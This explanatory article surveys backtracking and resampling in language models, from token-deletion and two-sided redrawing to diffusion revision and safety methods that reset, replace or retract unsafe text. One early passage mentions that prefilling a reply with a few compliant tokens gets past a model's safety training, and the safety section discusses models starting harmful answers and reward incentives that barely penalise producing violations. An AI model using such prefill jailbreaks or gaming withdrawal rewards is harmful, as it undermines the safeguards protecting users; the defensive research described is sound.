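# Backtracking and resampling in language models, compared with chain-of-thought reasoning

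## How a language model writes, and three things called backtracking

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. It writes by repeatedly choosing a continuation from its predictions and adding it to the text. The usual procedure has no step for deleting text, so a mistake remains part of the text that later predictions are based on. Backtracking is a loose name for several ways of dealing with such mistakes. Some methods delete the most recent text and resample, which means having the model write a new attempt from an earlier point. In other cases, the model writes a correction after the mistake and continues. This often happens in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before or while it answers.

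### One token at a time

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens are roughly whole words. Other languages break up more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, show a twelve-word German title that comes to 27 tokens. All the tokens that the model can read when it chooses the next one make up its context, and the part of a text from its start up to a given token is a prefix. For any context the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

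p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

This is the probability that token t is xₜ, given all the tokens before it. In the textbook's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Sampling means picking one of these at random in proportion to its probability. The chosen token then joins the context, and the model computes a new distribution. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The probability of a longer text is found the same way, by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it.

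Users can sharpen or flatten the distribution with a setting called temperature. In an earlier draft chapter of the textbook, *Large Language Models*, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. The same context then always yields the same text, so going back and trying again achieves nothing unless something else changes.

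Most large models use the transformer design, in which each new token draws on earlier ones through an operation called attention. At every layer, each token in the context has a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer compares a third list, the newest token's query, with all the keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. Recomputing every key and value for each new token would waste a lot of computation, so the program stores them in what is called the KV cache. *Caching*, a page in the documentation for Hugging Face's widely used software library, explains that each step adds one new key and value per layer, and that later tokens never change the entries already stored.

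If a model writes "7 × 6 = 48" and then "that is wrong", the second phrase adds new entries to the cache but does not change the keys and values stored for "48". Later tokens can attend to both the old and the new entries. Because the entries for a prefix do not depend on the text after it, a program can in principle cut the cache back together with the text.

### What one wrong token does

Once a wrong token is in the context, every later distribution depends on it. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) collects earlier findings on how much the opening of an answer can affect the rest. Someone can get past a model's safety training by starting its reply with just a few tokens of compliance. Researchers who start from each of the most probable first tokens in turn, then decode greedily, also find successful lines of reasoning that plain greedy decoding misses.

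Training gives the model little practice at continuing from its own mistakes. In the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token of an existing text, and the preceding tokens always come from that text, even where the model predicted something else. Its own mistakes enter the context only when it generates text. Cundy and Ermon (2023) point out in *SequenceMatch* that this training weights sequences by how often they occur in the data, and so leaves the model's behaviour on text unlike the data "essentially undetermined".

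There is a well-known argument that long outputs are therefore hopeless. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture given at Harvard, let e stand for the probability that any one token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. Each token then stays inside with probability 1 − e, and all n tokens do so with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of a text with no errors is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is about 63%. That chance is under 10% at 100 tokens and nearly 100% at 10,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

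*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for the number of steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete about ln s / ln p steps with an overall success rate of s. For a success rate of one half, a small increase in per-step accuracy, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the number of steps tenfold, from 69 to 693.

The algebra is correct, but it depends on assumptions that Miranda (2026) lists in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent of each other, and no error is recoverable.

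The formula behind the 63% gives the chance of a first error even if errors aren't independent, as long as the error rate on an error-free prefix stays constant, because there are no earlier errors for the first one to depend on. Dependence affects what happens after that. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of words with number values and had them keep a running total, one word per turn. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. It held steady in a group of models running in thinking mode, where the model writes a chain of thought in a separate channel before its answer.

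*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models such contamination with a simple recurrence, in which the error rate at step t is a base rate q plus c times the sum of all earlier error rates. Each step's rate is then (1 + c) times the one before, so the rate at step t is q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹. Nobody has fitted c to data here, so the value used below is only illustrative. If q and c are both 0.001, the error rate at the thousandth token is 2.7 times the starting rate, and the expected number of errors over the thousand tokens is about 1.7, compared with 1.0 without contamination.

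The error rate is also unlikely to stay constant when the preceding text is correct. In the running-total task, models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier total was correct, though the largest models showed almost none of this decline. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on long repetitive tasks can drop abruptly, whereas constant independent errors would produce a smooth exponential decline. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) that reliability should instead fall more slowly than the formula implies, because only a small share of tokens, perhaps 5 to 10%, carry decisions that can derail a text. Their paper synthesizes other people's results and reports no new measurements, and the two positions may both be right for different tasks.

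The assumption about recovery matters most for backtracking. Miranda's alternative is a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an on-track text goes off track with probability e, and an off-track text returns with probability r. In the long run, the text is on track a fraction r / (r + e) of the time, which is 91% when e = 0.001 and r = 0.01. This fraction does not shrink as the text grows. The chance that the text contains an error somewhere is still 63% after 1,000 tokens, but far fewer texts end up wrong. Miranda proposes this as a hypothesis to test against real systems that include a verifier, a program or model that judges whether a text is acceptable.

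Deleting mistakes lowers e, the rate of wrong tokens that remain in the text. Suppose a verifier catches nine in ten wrong tokens as soon as they appear, never rejects a right one, and has the model draw again after each rejection. Then e falls from 0.001 to about 0.0001, and the chance of at least one error in 1,000 tokens falls from 63% to under 10%. This is a best case, because real verifiers catch errors late and sometimes reject correct tokens.

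### One slip, handled in three ways

Researchers use the word "backtracking" for three operations. A model asked to compute 17 × 6 might split the multiplication in two and write "10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 48." The second product should be 42.

| How the slip is handled | What the model's context holds afterwards | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | What is 17 × 6? 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. Total: 102. | 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. Total: 102. |
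| Appended correction | What is 17 × 6? 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 48. Wait, that is wrong. 7 × 6 = 42. Total: 102. | 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 48. Wait, that is wrong. 7 × 6 = 42. Total: 102. |
| Withdrawn text | What is 17 × 6? 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 48. *(withdrawal marker)* 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. Total: 102. | 10 × 6 = 60. 7 × 6 = 42. Total: 102. |

In a rollback, the program removes "48" from the context and the model resumes writing from "7 × 6 =". The next token comes from the same distribution that produced "48", so "48" can come up again. Molnár and Tajti (2026) use "backtracking" in this sense in *Local Backtracking Mechanisms in Generative Modelling*. Their program deletes the last tokens and trims the KV cache to match. Cundy and Ermon also use it this way, and their model can choose a backspace action that deletes the previous token.

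In work on reasoning, backtracking usually means appending a correction while the earlier text stays in place. When the model writes "42", its context includes "48" and the remark that "48" was wrong, so it draws from a different distribution than when it wrote "48". *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines backtracking as the ability to revisit and revise earlier reasoning steps, and describes it formally as a move from a state sᵢ back to an earlier state sⱼ. The model returns to a position in the problem, such as a half-filled Sudoku grid, but the tokens of the abandoned attempt are still in the context.

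Studies of backtracking in this second sense often find it by searching for certain phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026) counts an attempt at a competition mathematics problem as backtracking if it contains "Wait", "Actually", "Hmm" or one of several similar expressions. Of 4,550 attempts, 1,584 did. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) uses a similar search, and a manual check of 100 matches found that 94% were real corrections or recalculations. Such a search would not detect rollbacks, because a rollback need not leave any of these words in the text.

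The third operation hides text from the reader but keeps it in the model's context. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to emit a special reset token after an unsafe opening and then start the answer again. The software removes everything up to and including that token before it returns the answer, but the unsafe opening stays in the context while the model writes the new one. A user who sees only the final answer could not distinguish this from a rollback, although the way the model produces it is much closer to appending a correction.

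(The word has at least one further use. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) it means that a model's leading answer changes between internal steps, with no text involved.)

### Three questions to ask of any method

Either the model itself or a separate program can trigger going back. The model does so in the case of the backspace action and the reset token. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead uses a separate check, and goes back when the code written so far can no longer be valid. Molnár and Tajti tried a simple rule that goes back when the probability of the chosen tokens drops below its recent average. They also tried a small trained network whose input is a few statistics, such as the model's confidence, and not the text. Such a network can detect low confidence, but it may miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

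Methods differ in how far back they go. Cundy and Ermon's action deletes one token at a time, though the model can repeat it. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) goes back a fixed number of tokens once it detects a deviation, then adjusts the model's internal activity from that point. Its scores on a test of truthfulness generally rose as the distance grew from 2 tokens to 20, because the adjustment could begin earlier. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model specifies how many tokens to delete. That paper objects to full resets because they can discard a long, sound passage to repair a short one. Going back too little can also fail, because the error may lie well before the point where it becomes visible. In one *AdapTrack* example, the model chose the opening of a function name with a probability of about 60%, but given which continuations were valid, the probability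 should have been 0.55%. Redrawing only the token after that opening would leave the bad choice in place.

The methods differ in whether they keep rejected text in the context. Cundy and Ermon delete it because a token that takes the text outside anything in the data may have no natural continuation that leads back. Zhang and colleagues keep the failed opening because it can help the model write a safer answer. In the arithmetic example, the question is whether leaving "48" visible makes the model more or less likely to write "42" on the next attempt.

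## Deleting tokens: backspace, window resampling and editing

Published text contains almost no record of what its writers deleted, so a model trained to predict such text has to learn deletion some other way. Researchers have tried adding a backspace action, training the model to resample a token once it has the next one, and giving the model a cursor. Diffusion language models write a whole block of text in parallel and can, in principle, still change any token in the block.

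### A backspace action

SequenceMatch (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) treats text generation as a series of decisions. The state is the sequence written so far, and at each step the model's action is either to append one token from the vocabulary or to use the backspace.

Without the backspace, this is ordinary generation described in other words. With it, the model can pass through the same sequence several times, so the probability of a text is no longer a simple product over its tokens. Cundy and Ermon therefore work with the occupancy measure, which records how often the model has written sequence s and then takes action a:

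ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) p(a | s) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the text is s after t actions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The goal of training is to bring the model's occupancy measure close to that of the data.

How "close" is defined matters a lot here. Ordinary training maximises the likelihood of the data, which amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the probability of a sequence in the data and Q its probability under the model. If a sequence never occurs in the data, P is zero and its term vanishes, so ordinary training leaves the model's behaviour on that sequence undetermined.

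SequenceMatch uses a chi-squared divergence between the data and an even mixture of the data and the model's own output. Written out, it is

½ Σ (P − Q)² / (P + Q)

When P is zero, the term becomes Q/2, so the model is now penalized for everything it writes that the data lacks. Because the occupancy measure counts every step, a model that continues after a bad token keeps being penalized, while one that deletes the token immediately avoids most of the further penalty.

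Nobody knows the data's true probability for every sequence, so this divergence can't be computed directly. A common workaround is to train a second network, a critic, to tell the model's text from the data, but training two networks against each other is often unstable. Cundy and Ermon adapt a result from imitation learning, the study of learning behaviour from demonstrations, to show that the model's own output scores can replace the critic. Their loss needs only sequences from the data and from the model. They store 1,000 of the model's recent samples and use each about eight times.

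Deletion also makes efficient training harder. A transformer normally learns from every position of a text in a single pass, but the list "a, b, backspace" records actions, and the state it leads to is just "a". The program therefore replaces the backspace with a second copy of "a", gives the copy the original's position number, and blocks all later tokens from attending to the first "a" and to "b". Later tokens are then processed as if "b" had never existed, and one pass still covers the whole sequence. The masking adds almost no overhead, but with 1,024-token sequences, a training step took about five times as long as in ordinary training once the time for generating samples was included.

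Using the backspace takes little compute, because the program only has to cut back the KV cache. Cundy and Ermon show that adding or removing tokens at the end are the only edits that take so little. A change in the middle of the text would force the model to recompute everything after it.

To teach the model when to delete, the training program occasionally inserts a random token into a data sequence and follows it with a backspace. In a test on sums in different number bases, SequenceMatch brought only a small improvement without these inserted errors, because the model had no examples of backspacing to learn from.

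Cundy and Ermon used SequenceMatch to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on 5,000 of these sums, and it beat ordinary training both with and without the same noisy data. In multiplication, accuracy was 49% with ordinary training, 50% with the noisy data added, and 56% with SequenceMatch. On web text, SequenceMatch raised the MAUVE score, which approaches 1 as generated text becomes statistically similar to human text, from 0.85 to 0.91.

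This gain may come largely from the new training objective rather than from deleting tokens. With the ordinary objective, a model with a backspace scored 0.84 on web text, no better than one without. The comparison doesn't include a model with the new objective and no backspace, so it is hard to tell how much deleting contributes.

### Whose mistakes the model deleted

Most of the evidence that SequenceMatch's model uses backspace well comes from errors the model didn't make itself. In one test, Cundy and Ermon added random digits to the start of the answers to four sums. The model deleted the incorrect digits every time. Two of the four final answers are correct, although Cundy and Ermon report three in the caption.

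In another test, they replaced the last token of a news or web passage with a random one. The model usually deleted it straight away. The exception was a passage about an election that read "A recount is not automatic," followed by the random word "operations". The model kept the word and continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said", making "operations" part of a job title.

Cundy and Ermon print one example of the model correcting its own errors, from a test on translating English into French. The model wrote the stray token "call", deleted it and wrote "rentrait", then replaced a misspelt ending of "bureau". They report seeing such corrections in the generated translations, but do not say how often the model used the backspace or how often it was right to.

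### Redrawing a token with the next one in view

A backspace returns the model to a prefix it has already continued once, with no new information. Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025), in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*, instead have the model redraw a token after it has seen what comes next. They call the method Resample-Previous-Tokens. In its simplest form the model first writes two tokens in the usual way, then alternates between two draws:

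xᵢ ~ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ₊₁)

xᵢ₊₁ ~ p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ)

In the first line, the model resamples the earlier token given everything before it and the one token after it. In the second, it resamples the later token as usual. After one or more rounds, the window moves on.

An ordinary model can't make the first kind of draw because it only predicts forwards. Gat and colleagues trained a model to do this by swapping neighbouring tokens in the training text. If the text is x₁ x₂ x₃ x₄, the model may receive x₁ x₂ x₄ and have to predict x₃. An extra input marks the position to predict. They altered half of the training sequences, making about 80 swaps in each 4,096-token sequence.

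The method should help because a gap is easier to fill with text on both sides. In training, the loss for predicting a token from both sides quickly fell well below the loss for ordinary prediction. The theory is more demanding. Gat and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error of each method. Suppose ordinary predictions have error ε and two-sided ones rε. The bound for redrawing is then lower only if

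κ (1 + r) < 2

The constant κ depends on the language. Under one of the paper's definitions, it is at least 1, and it is larger when the influence of the starting text fades slowly over repeated redrawing. If two-sided prediction halves the error, κ has to be below 1.33, which is hard to satisfy when tokens are closely linked. Suppose a model writes "San Francisco" where the right answer is "Los Angeles". Given "Francisco", it will redraw "San", and given "San", it will redraw "Francisco", so the error remains.

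The practical test used an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Gat and colleagues took the version saved after 900 billion tokens and trained it on the remaining 100 billion with swaps, so its training used the same amount of text as the ordinary model's. During generation, the model took the most probable token in each redraw and accepted it only if its probability was above 0.9. Gat and colleagues report relative gains of roughly 10% on reasoning and coding. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, and those listed by programming language come from versions of one coding test.

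| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Training with swaps, no redrawing | Training with swaps, 1.5 rounds of redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (code) | 25.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 39.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35.2 | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| C++ | 28.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| C# | 17.7 | 22.8 | 22.2 |
| PHP | 28.5 | 26.1 | 25.5 |
| Bash | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Java | 37.9 | 38.3 | 41.1 |
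| TypeScript | 35.8 | 37.7 | 38.4 |
| Mean | 28.3 | 29.8 | 30.5 |

The mean score rises by about 8% in relative terms, and two-thirds of that rise appears before the model redraws anything. Learning to predict in both directions seems to have made the model slightly better even without redrawing. Redrawing clearly helps in mathematics and Java and adds nothing in C++ or Bash. Some of the differences are probably noise. The 900-billion-token version of the ordinary model already scored 22.8 on C#, so the large gain there reflects a drop in that model's score late in training.

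### A cursor that moves and deletes

*Reviser* (Diab, 2026) lets a small model edit text more like a person at a keyboard. The model can insert a token at the cursor, move the cursor, delete the token to the cursor's left, or stop, and a separate program applies these actions to the text. Earlier models that could edit out of order usually needed many passes over the whole text, whereas Reviser needs one ordinary step per action, or about 1.2 to 1.5 steps for every token it keeps.

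Unlike SequenceMatch, Reviser gives its model the list of all its past actions as context, not the edited text. A deleted token therefore stays in the context, followed by the action that deleted it, much as with the reset token of Zhang and colleagues.

To teach deletion, Diab replaces about one token in twenty in the training text with a sequence of a wrong token, a deletion and the right token. The wrong token comes from within four positions in the same text. The training loss excludes predicting the wrong token, so the model learns to delete such tokens without learning to write them.

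Diab then inserted a single token as if the model had just generated it, and measured the probability that the next action was a delete.

| Planted token | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|
| A repeat of the token to its left | 0.85–0.87 |
| A token from nearby in the text, as in training | 0.51–0.53 |
| A random token | 0.14–0.19 |
| A plausible substitute, drawn from the language model GPT-2 | 0.05 |
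| The correct token | 0.04 |

The model is good at catching stutters. It hardly distinguishes a plausible wrong token from a correct one.

Which errors the model deletes depends heavily on the errors it was trained on. When Diab drew the wrong tokens from the vocabulary according to how common they are, the probability of deleting a random token rose to 0.43 and that of deleting a repeat fell to 0.15. With plausible wrong tokens from GPT-2, the probabilities were only 0.09 and 0.10. Versions trained to correct the error one or more tokens later wrote less fluently. Diab's probe checks only the very next action, so it could not measure whether these versions deleted errors at the delay they were trained on.

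Unlike the SequenceMatch experiments, this experiment provides good data on how models delete tokens unprompted. The models deleted about three tokens for every hundred in the finished text, and all but 15 of the 68,526 deletions removed the most recent token. GPT-2 gave 68% of the deleted tokens a probability below 0.01, compared with 23% of the tokens that stayed. After a deletion, the model wrote a different token 94% of the time, and in about 70% of deletions the replacement was more probable than the original.

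So the models do remove their own unlikely choices, but it is less clear that readers would notice. The finished texts were no less repetitive. Two AI judges, Claude and Codex, both usually preferred the text of an ordinary model of the same size, and adding deletion barely changed how often they chose Reviser's text. These models are very small, with 100 million and 300 million parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

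Deletion helped more clearly when the task was to revise an existing draft. Diab trained a version of the cursor model for this and compared it with a model that rewrites the draft from the beginning. The cursor model needed a third as many steps and scored higher on a general editing benchmark, mostly because it left alone text that the rewriter changed needlessly. The rewriter was better at correcting grammar and at leaving finished sentences unchanged. Diab gave both models the revised sentences from one set of human revisions, with the same instruction to improve them. The cursor model returned only 4–5% of them unchanged, while the rewriter returned 26–30%.

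### Revision in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blanks or random tokens. It predicts every position at once, keeps some of the predictions, and repeats until the block is finished. Each prediction can use tokens on both sides, so the model could in principle revise any position at any time.

Many models that start from blanks are run by programs that never change a position once it is filled. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, studied four such models. Their standard programs fill whichever blanks the model is most confident about, in any order. In one solution, the model wrote "miles" before it had worked out the "15" in front of it. The most harmful token to guess early is the one that ends the answer, because everything else must then fit into the space before it. One of the models, LLaDA, solved 77.7%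 of a set of school mathematics problems when it wrote in blocks of 32 tokens, but only 13.2% with a single block of 256. Making it fill the leftmost blank at every step raised the score to 79.3% without any revision.

DiffusionGemma, an open model from Google DeepMind, can revise tokens as it generates text. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it starts with a block of 256 random tokens and refines them over an average of about 12 passes. In each pass, it draws a candidate for every position and ranks the positions by entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. It accepts the most certain candidates until their combined entropy reaches a set limit, then fills the other positions with new random tokens. The next pass repeats this for every position, so it can replace tokens that were accepted earlier.

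A rejected candidate can still influence the next pass. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that each pass also supplies the next with a probability-weighted average of the possible tokens at every position, including those that were rejected. Revision stops when the block is finished. According to *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026), the program then encodes the finished block again and adds it to the history used to generate later blocks.

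Two groups tested whether the ability to revise matters by freezing each token the first time the model accepted it. When Makarov and colleagues did this on 2,361 problems with the default settings, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 91.5%. Freezing only the tokens accepted before the text to their left was settled caused a drop 81% as large. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen tokens caused a drop 60% as large, so early guesses benefit more from revision than other tokens do, though not overwhelmingly.

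In *RES*, Pynadath, Perez-Nieves and colleagues (2026) also loosened the entropy bound, so that the model accepted more tokens in each pass and wrote faster. Average accuracy on two coding benchmarks and one science benchmark fell from 73% to about 20% when they froze accepted tokens, but stayed near 70% when tokens could still change. At the default bound, 97% to 99% of accepted positions never changed, which fits the small loss that Makarov and colleagues measured. Revisions continued when Pynadath and colleagues stopped refilling rejected positions with random tokens, so they don't depend on the random refills.

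These results show that revision is valuable to a model that predicts many tokens at once. When the model fills two positions in the same pass, it chooses each token independently, so the two may clash. An ordinary model that writes one token at a time does not make this mistake. The fall from 73% to 20% is therefore weak evidence of how much an ordinary model would gain from revision.

Keeping tokens open to revision also takes extra time. By the twentieth pass, more than half of the positions in a block already held their final tokens, but the model was still recomputing them. Pynadath and colleagues changed the program so that it finalises a run of accepted tokens at the left edge and leaves the rest open. The model then produced 25.5 tokens per pass instead of 19.3. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks fell from 80.7% to 78.8%, mostly because the score on an instruction-following test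 dropped by 10.7 percentage points.

### Mistakes that look right

Reviser's planted-error test allows a rough estimate of how useful deletion is against mistakes that fit the text. Suppose one token in twenty is wrong but plausible, and the model deletes such tokens with probability 0.05 and correct ones with probability 0.04. Only about 6% of its deletions would then remove a mistake, compared with 5% if it deleted at random. If the wrong tokens were repeats, about 53% of its deletions would remove a mistake.

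The effect on long texts would be just as small. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token text with a 63% chance of an error, a model that caught one plausible error in twenty, and always replaced it correctly, would lower that chance to 61%.

This is to be expected, because a model deciding whether to delete the token it has just written has the same weights and earlier text as when it wrote it. The only addition is one more step of computation that takes the token as input. That step is enough to detect an unlucky draw, such as a token with a probability below 0.01. But if the model ranked the token as the best choice when writing it, it will probably still rank it that way one step later.

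SequenceMatch's results on sums are a partial exception, because the model deleted planted wrong digits even though a wrong digit can look as natural as a right one. But the question determines the correct digit in a sum, and the model had trained on thousands of similar problems. In most writing, the earlier text allows several continuations, and a mistake becomes apparent only when something later contradicts it.

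For blank-filling diffusion models, *BackPlay* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses that later text directly. It leaves the model unchanged and trains a small additional network to estimate the probability that each token already in place is right. The network is trained on the model's own mistakes. The program takes tokens that the model predicted when most of the text was still blank and puts them into a version with much more of the text filled in, where some that seemed reasonable at first no longer fit. During generation, the program periodically blanks the most doubtful tokens so that the model can fill them again. This improved the balance between speed and accuracy in mathematics and coding.

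A second attempt can still repeat the first. Liu and colleagues found that the network could keep rejecting a token while the model kept putting it back, because the surrounding text had not changed enough to alter the output of either. Their program keeps a list of recently blanked positions and does not blank them again for a while, which stops the loop but leaves the doubtful token in place.

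## Withdrawing unsafe text: reset, replacement and retraction

Safety researchers have developed backtracking furthest. A model may begin to comply with a harmful request, or include one offensive sentence in an otherwise good answer, and the company running it wants that text removed. Zhang and colleagues trained models to withdraw the whole answer and start again. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained them to replace a single passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, a follow-up with the same lead author, has the model retract a stated number of tokens. In all three, the reader no longer sees the text, but it stays in the model's context. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system that removes it from both the reader's view and the context.

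Only the last of these is a rollback. Let x be the text that stays in place (the request and any sound part of the answer), u the unsafe text, and m the marker that the model writes to withdraw it. After a rollback, the model draws its new text y from

p(y | x)

After a withdrawal, it draws from

p(y | x, u, m)

| Method | What triggers it | What the reader loses | What the model still reads |
|---|---|---|---|
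| Reset | The model writes a reset token | The whole answer so far | The whole failed answer |
| Replacement | The model writes a marker and copies out the bad passage | That passage | The passage, twice |
| Retraction | The model names a type of violation and a number of tokens | That many tokens | The passage, once |
| Rollback with a guard model | A separate model judges the text unsafe | The most recent tokens, before they are shown | None of the removed text |

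### Starting the answer again

Zhang and colleagues begin with ordinary safety data, in which each request comes with a safe answer and an unsafe one. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, checks random openings of the unsafe answer until it finds one it judges unsafe. The first stage of training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The model receives the request and the unsafe opening, and learns to write the reset token followed by the safe answer. With y⁺ for the safe answer, the loss is

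−log p(m, y⁺ | x, u) − log p(y⁺ | x)

The unsafe opening u appears only as a condition, so the model learns to respond to it without learning to write it. The second term is the ordinary training objective for the safe answer.

After this stage alone, the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B used the reset token only 0.2% of the time on 1,033 harmful requests. The second stage is direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of texts and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In some pairs, the better text is an unsafe opening, a reset and a safe answer, and the worse text is the complete unsafe answer. Both begin with the same opening, so its probability cancels out and the pair trains only the choice between resetting and carrying on. In the other pairs, the better text is a plain safe answer, and the worse one resets partway through that answer and then turns unsafe. After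 the second stage, the model reset 49.9% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues state in their abstract that unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, a fourfold improvement. Their results table gives a starting rate of 5.2% for the same model trained on the same data without resets, so the improvement is about 3.5-fold. In that table, 6.1% is the rate for a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, after reset training, down from 10.8%.

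The difference was larger when the models sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of decoding greedily. The comparison Llama model then gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of requests, and the reset model to 2.8%. Even when the comparison model answered twice and only the safer answer was kept, it was unsafe more often than the reset model answering once. The effect on answer quality was small and inconsistent. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, Llama's score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

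Zhang and colleagues allow only one reset per answer, whereas SequenceMatch allows repeated backspaces. This limit lets them use standard training methods. Answers written after a reset were almost always safe, so keeping the unsafe opening in context evidently did not lead the model back to unsafe text. But the model had been trained to write safe answers after a reset. Zhang and colleagues keep the opening on the grounds that it can help the model write a safer answer, which is plausible, but they did not test a version that removed it.

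### Replacing or retracting a passage

Sel and colleagues designed BSAFE for cases such as when a model writes pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. Their model writes a backtrack marker, copies out the offending passage, writes a replace marker, and then writes a substitute, instead of starting again. In one of their examples, an answer about good leaders, the correction changes "He is smart and confident" to "They are smart and confident".

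The copy identifies exactly which words to replace, but it also puts the offending passage in the model's context a second time. Each marker can be specific to a policy, such as one on racism or medical information. A company could then make the model less likely to produce the medical marker for a medical researcher without changing the other markers.

Sel and colleagues created BSAFE's training data by having Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers. The answers began normally and then turned harmful, and the same model wrote a correction for each harmful passage. For the main test, they prepared 100 similar answers, each ending just after a harmful passage had begun. An ordinary instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases. A reset method from another group reduced this to 45%, and BSAFE reduced it to 9%. The test closely resembles BSAFE's training data, which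 probably exaggerates its lead over resetting. On a separate set of 300 harmful requests, BSAFE also reduced the rate of harmful responses from 61.0% to 5.7%.

Sel and colleagues found almost no loss of ability on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, where scores moved by half a point or less. However, their fine-tuning data included the training problems from both benchmarks, so a loss was unlikely to show. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* reports a large loss on general chat requests. When Gemini 2.0 compared the answers, a model trained on BSAFE-style data won 28.2% of the comparisons and a standard instruction-tuned model won 71.8%.

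The follow-up attributes this to the data, which tended to be generic questions with mediocre answers. Its own data starts from good answers written by the model to be trained. A program inserts a harmful passage into each answer, so the exact length of the passage is known and the original answer supplies the correct continuation. The model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons, against 50.6% for the standard one. Most of the loss in quality therefore seems to have come from poor training examples rather than from learning to backtrack.

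The follow-up also shortens the correction. The model writes one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to retract, then continues. Because it does not copy out any text, it writes about 73 fewer tokens per correction than BSAFE, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on a hosted model. The program removes the retracted tokens only from the text sent to the reader and leaves the KV cache unchanged, although the paper describes the tokens as deleted and discarded.

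After supervised fine-tuning, the model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers and receives a reward for each. Another language model, the critic, looks for violations.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer without retracting anything | +1 |
| Retracts a real violation and continues well | +1 |
| Retracts a real violation but continues badly | −0.2 |
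| Retracts text that was not a violation | −0.5 |
| Leaves a violation in place | −1 |

These rewards determine how sure the model should be before it retracts. If a passage has probability q of being a violation, and the model would continue well after retracting it, the expected reward is q − 0.5(1 − q) for retracting and (1 − q) − q for leaving the passage. The two are equal when q = 3/7, so retracting has the higher expected reward once a violation is more than about 43% likely. A safe answer also gets the same reward as a harmful passage that the model successfully withdraws, so the model gains little from avoiding the passage in the first place.

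The instruction-tuned models gave harmful answers to 24% to 28% of harmful requests from the LMSYS benchmark, depending on the model. Supervised training on the new data reduced this to 14% to 17%, and adding reinforcement learning reduced it to 1% or 2%. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by at most 0.3 points. The near-even result in the chat comparison was for the new supervised data, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning affected the quality of ordinary conversation.

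### A safety method that does roll back

In the system built by Hu and colleagues, a guard model triggers backtracking, rather than the model writing the answer. The guard checks the answer every 20 tokens, while the program holds back the latest 40 tokens from the reader. If the guard classifies the text as unsafe, the program deletes those 40 tokens, cuts the KV cache back to match, and has the writing model generate that stretch again. It makes up to five attempts.

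Rolling back and resampling made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 12.28% of a set of test requests with no intervention, and to 10.06% with rollback and ordinary resampling. One likely reason is that the text from which the model resumes may already be leading towards a harmful answer.

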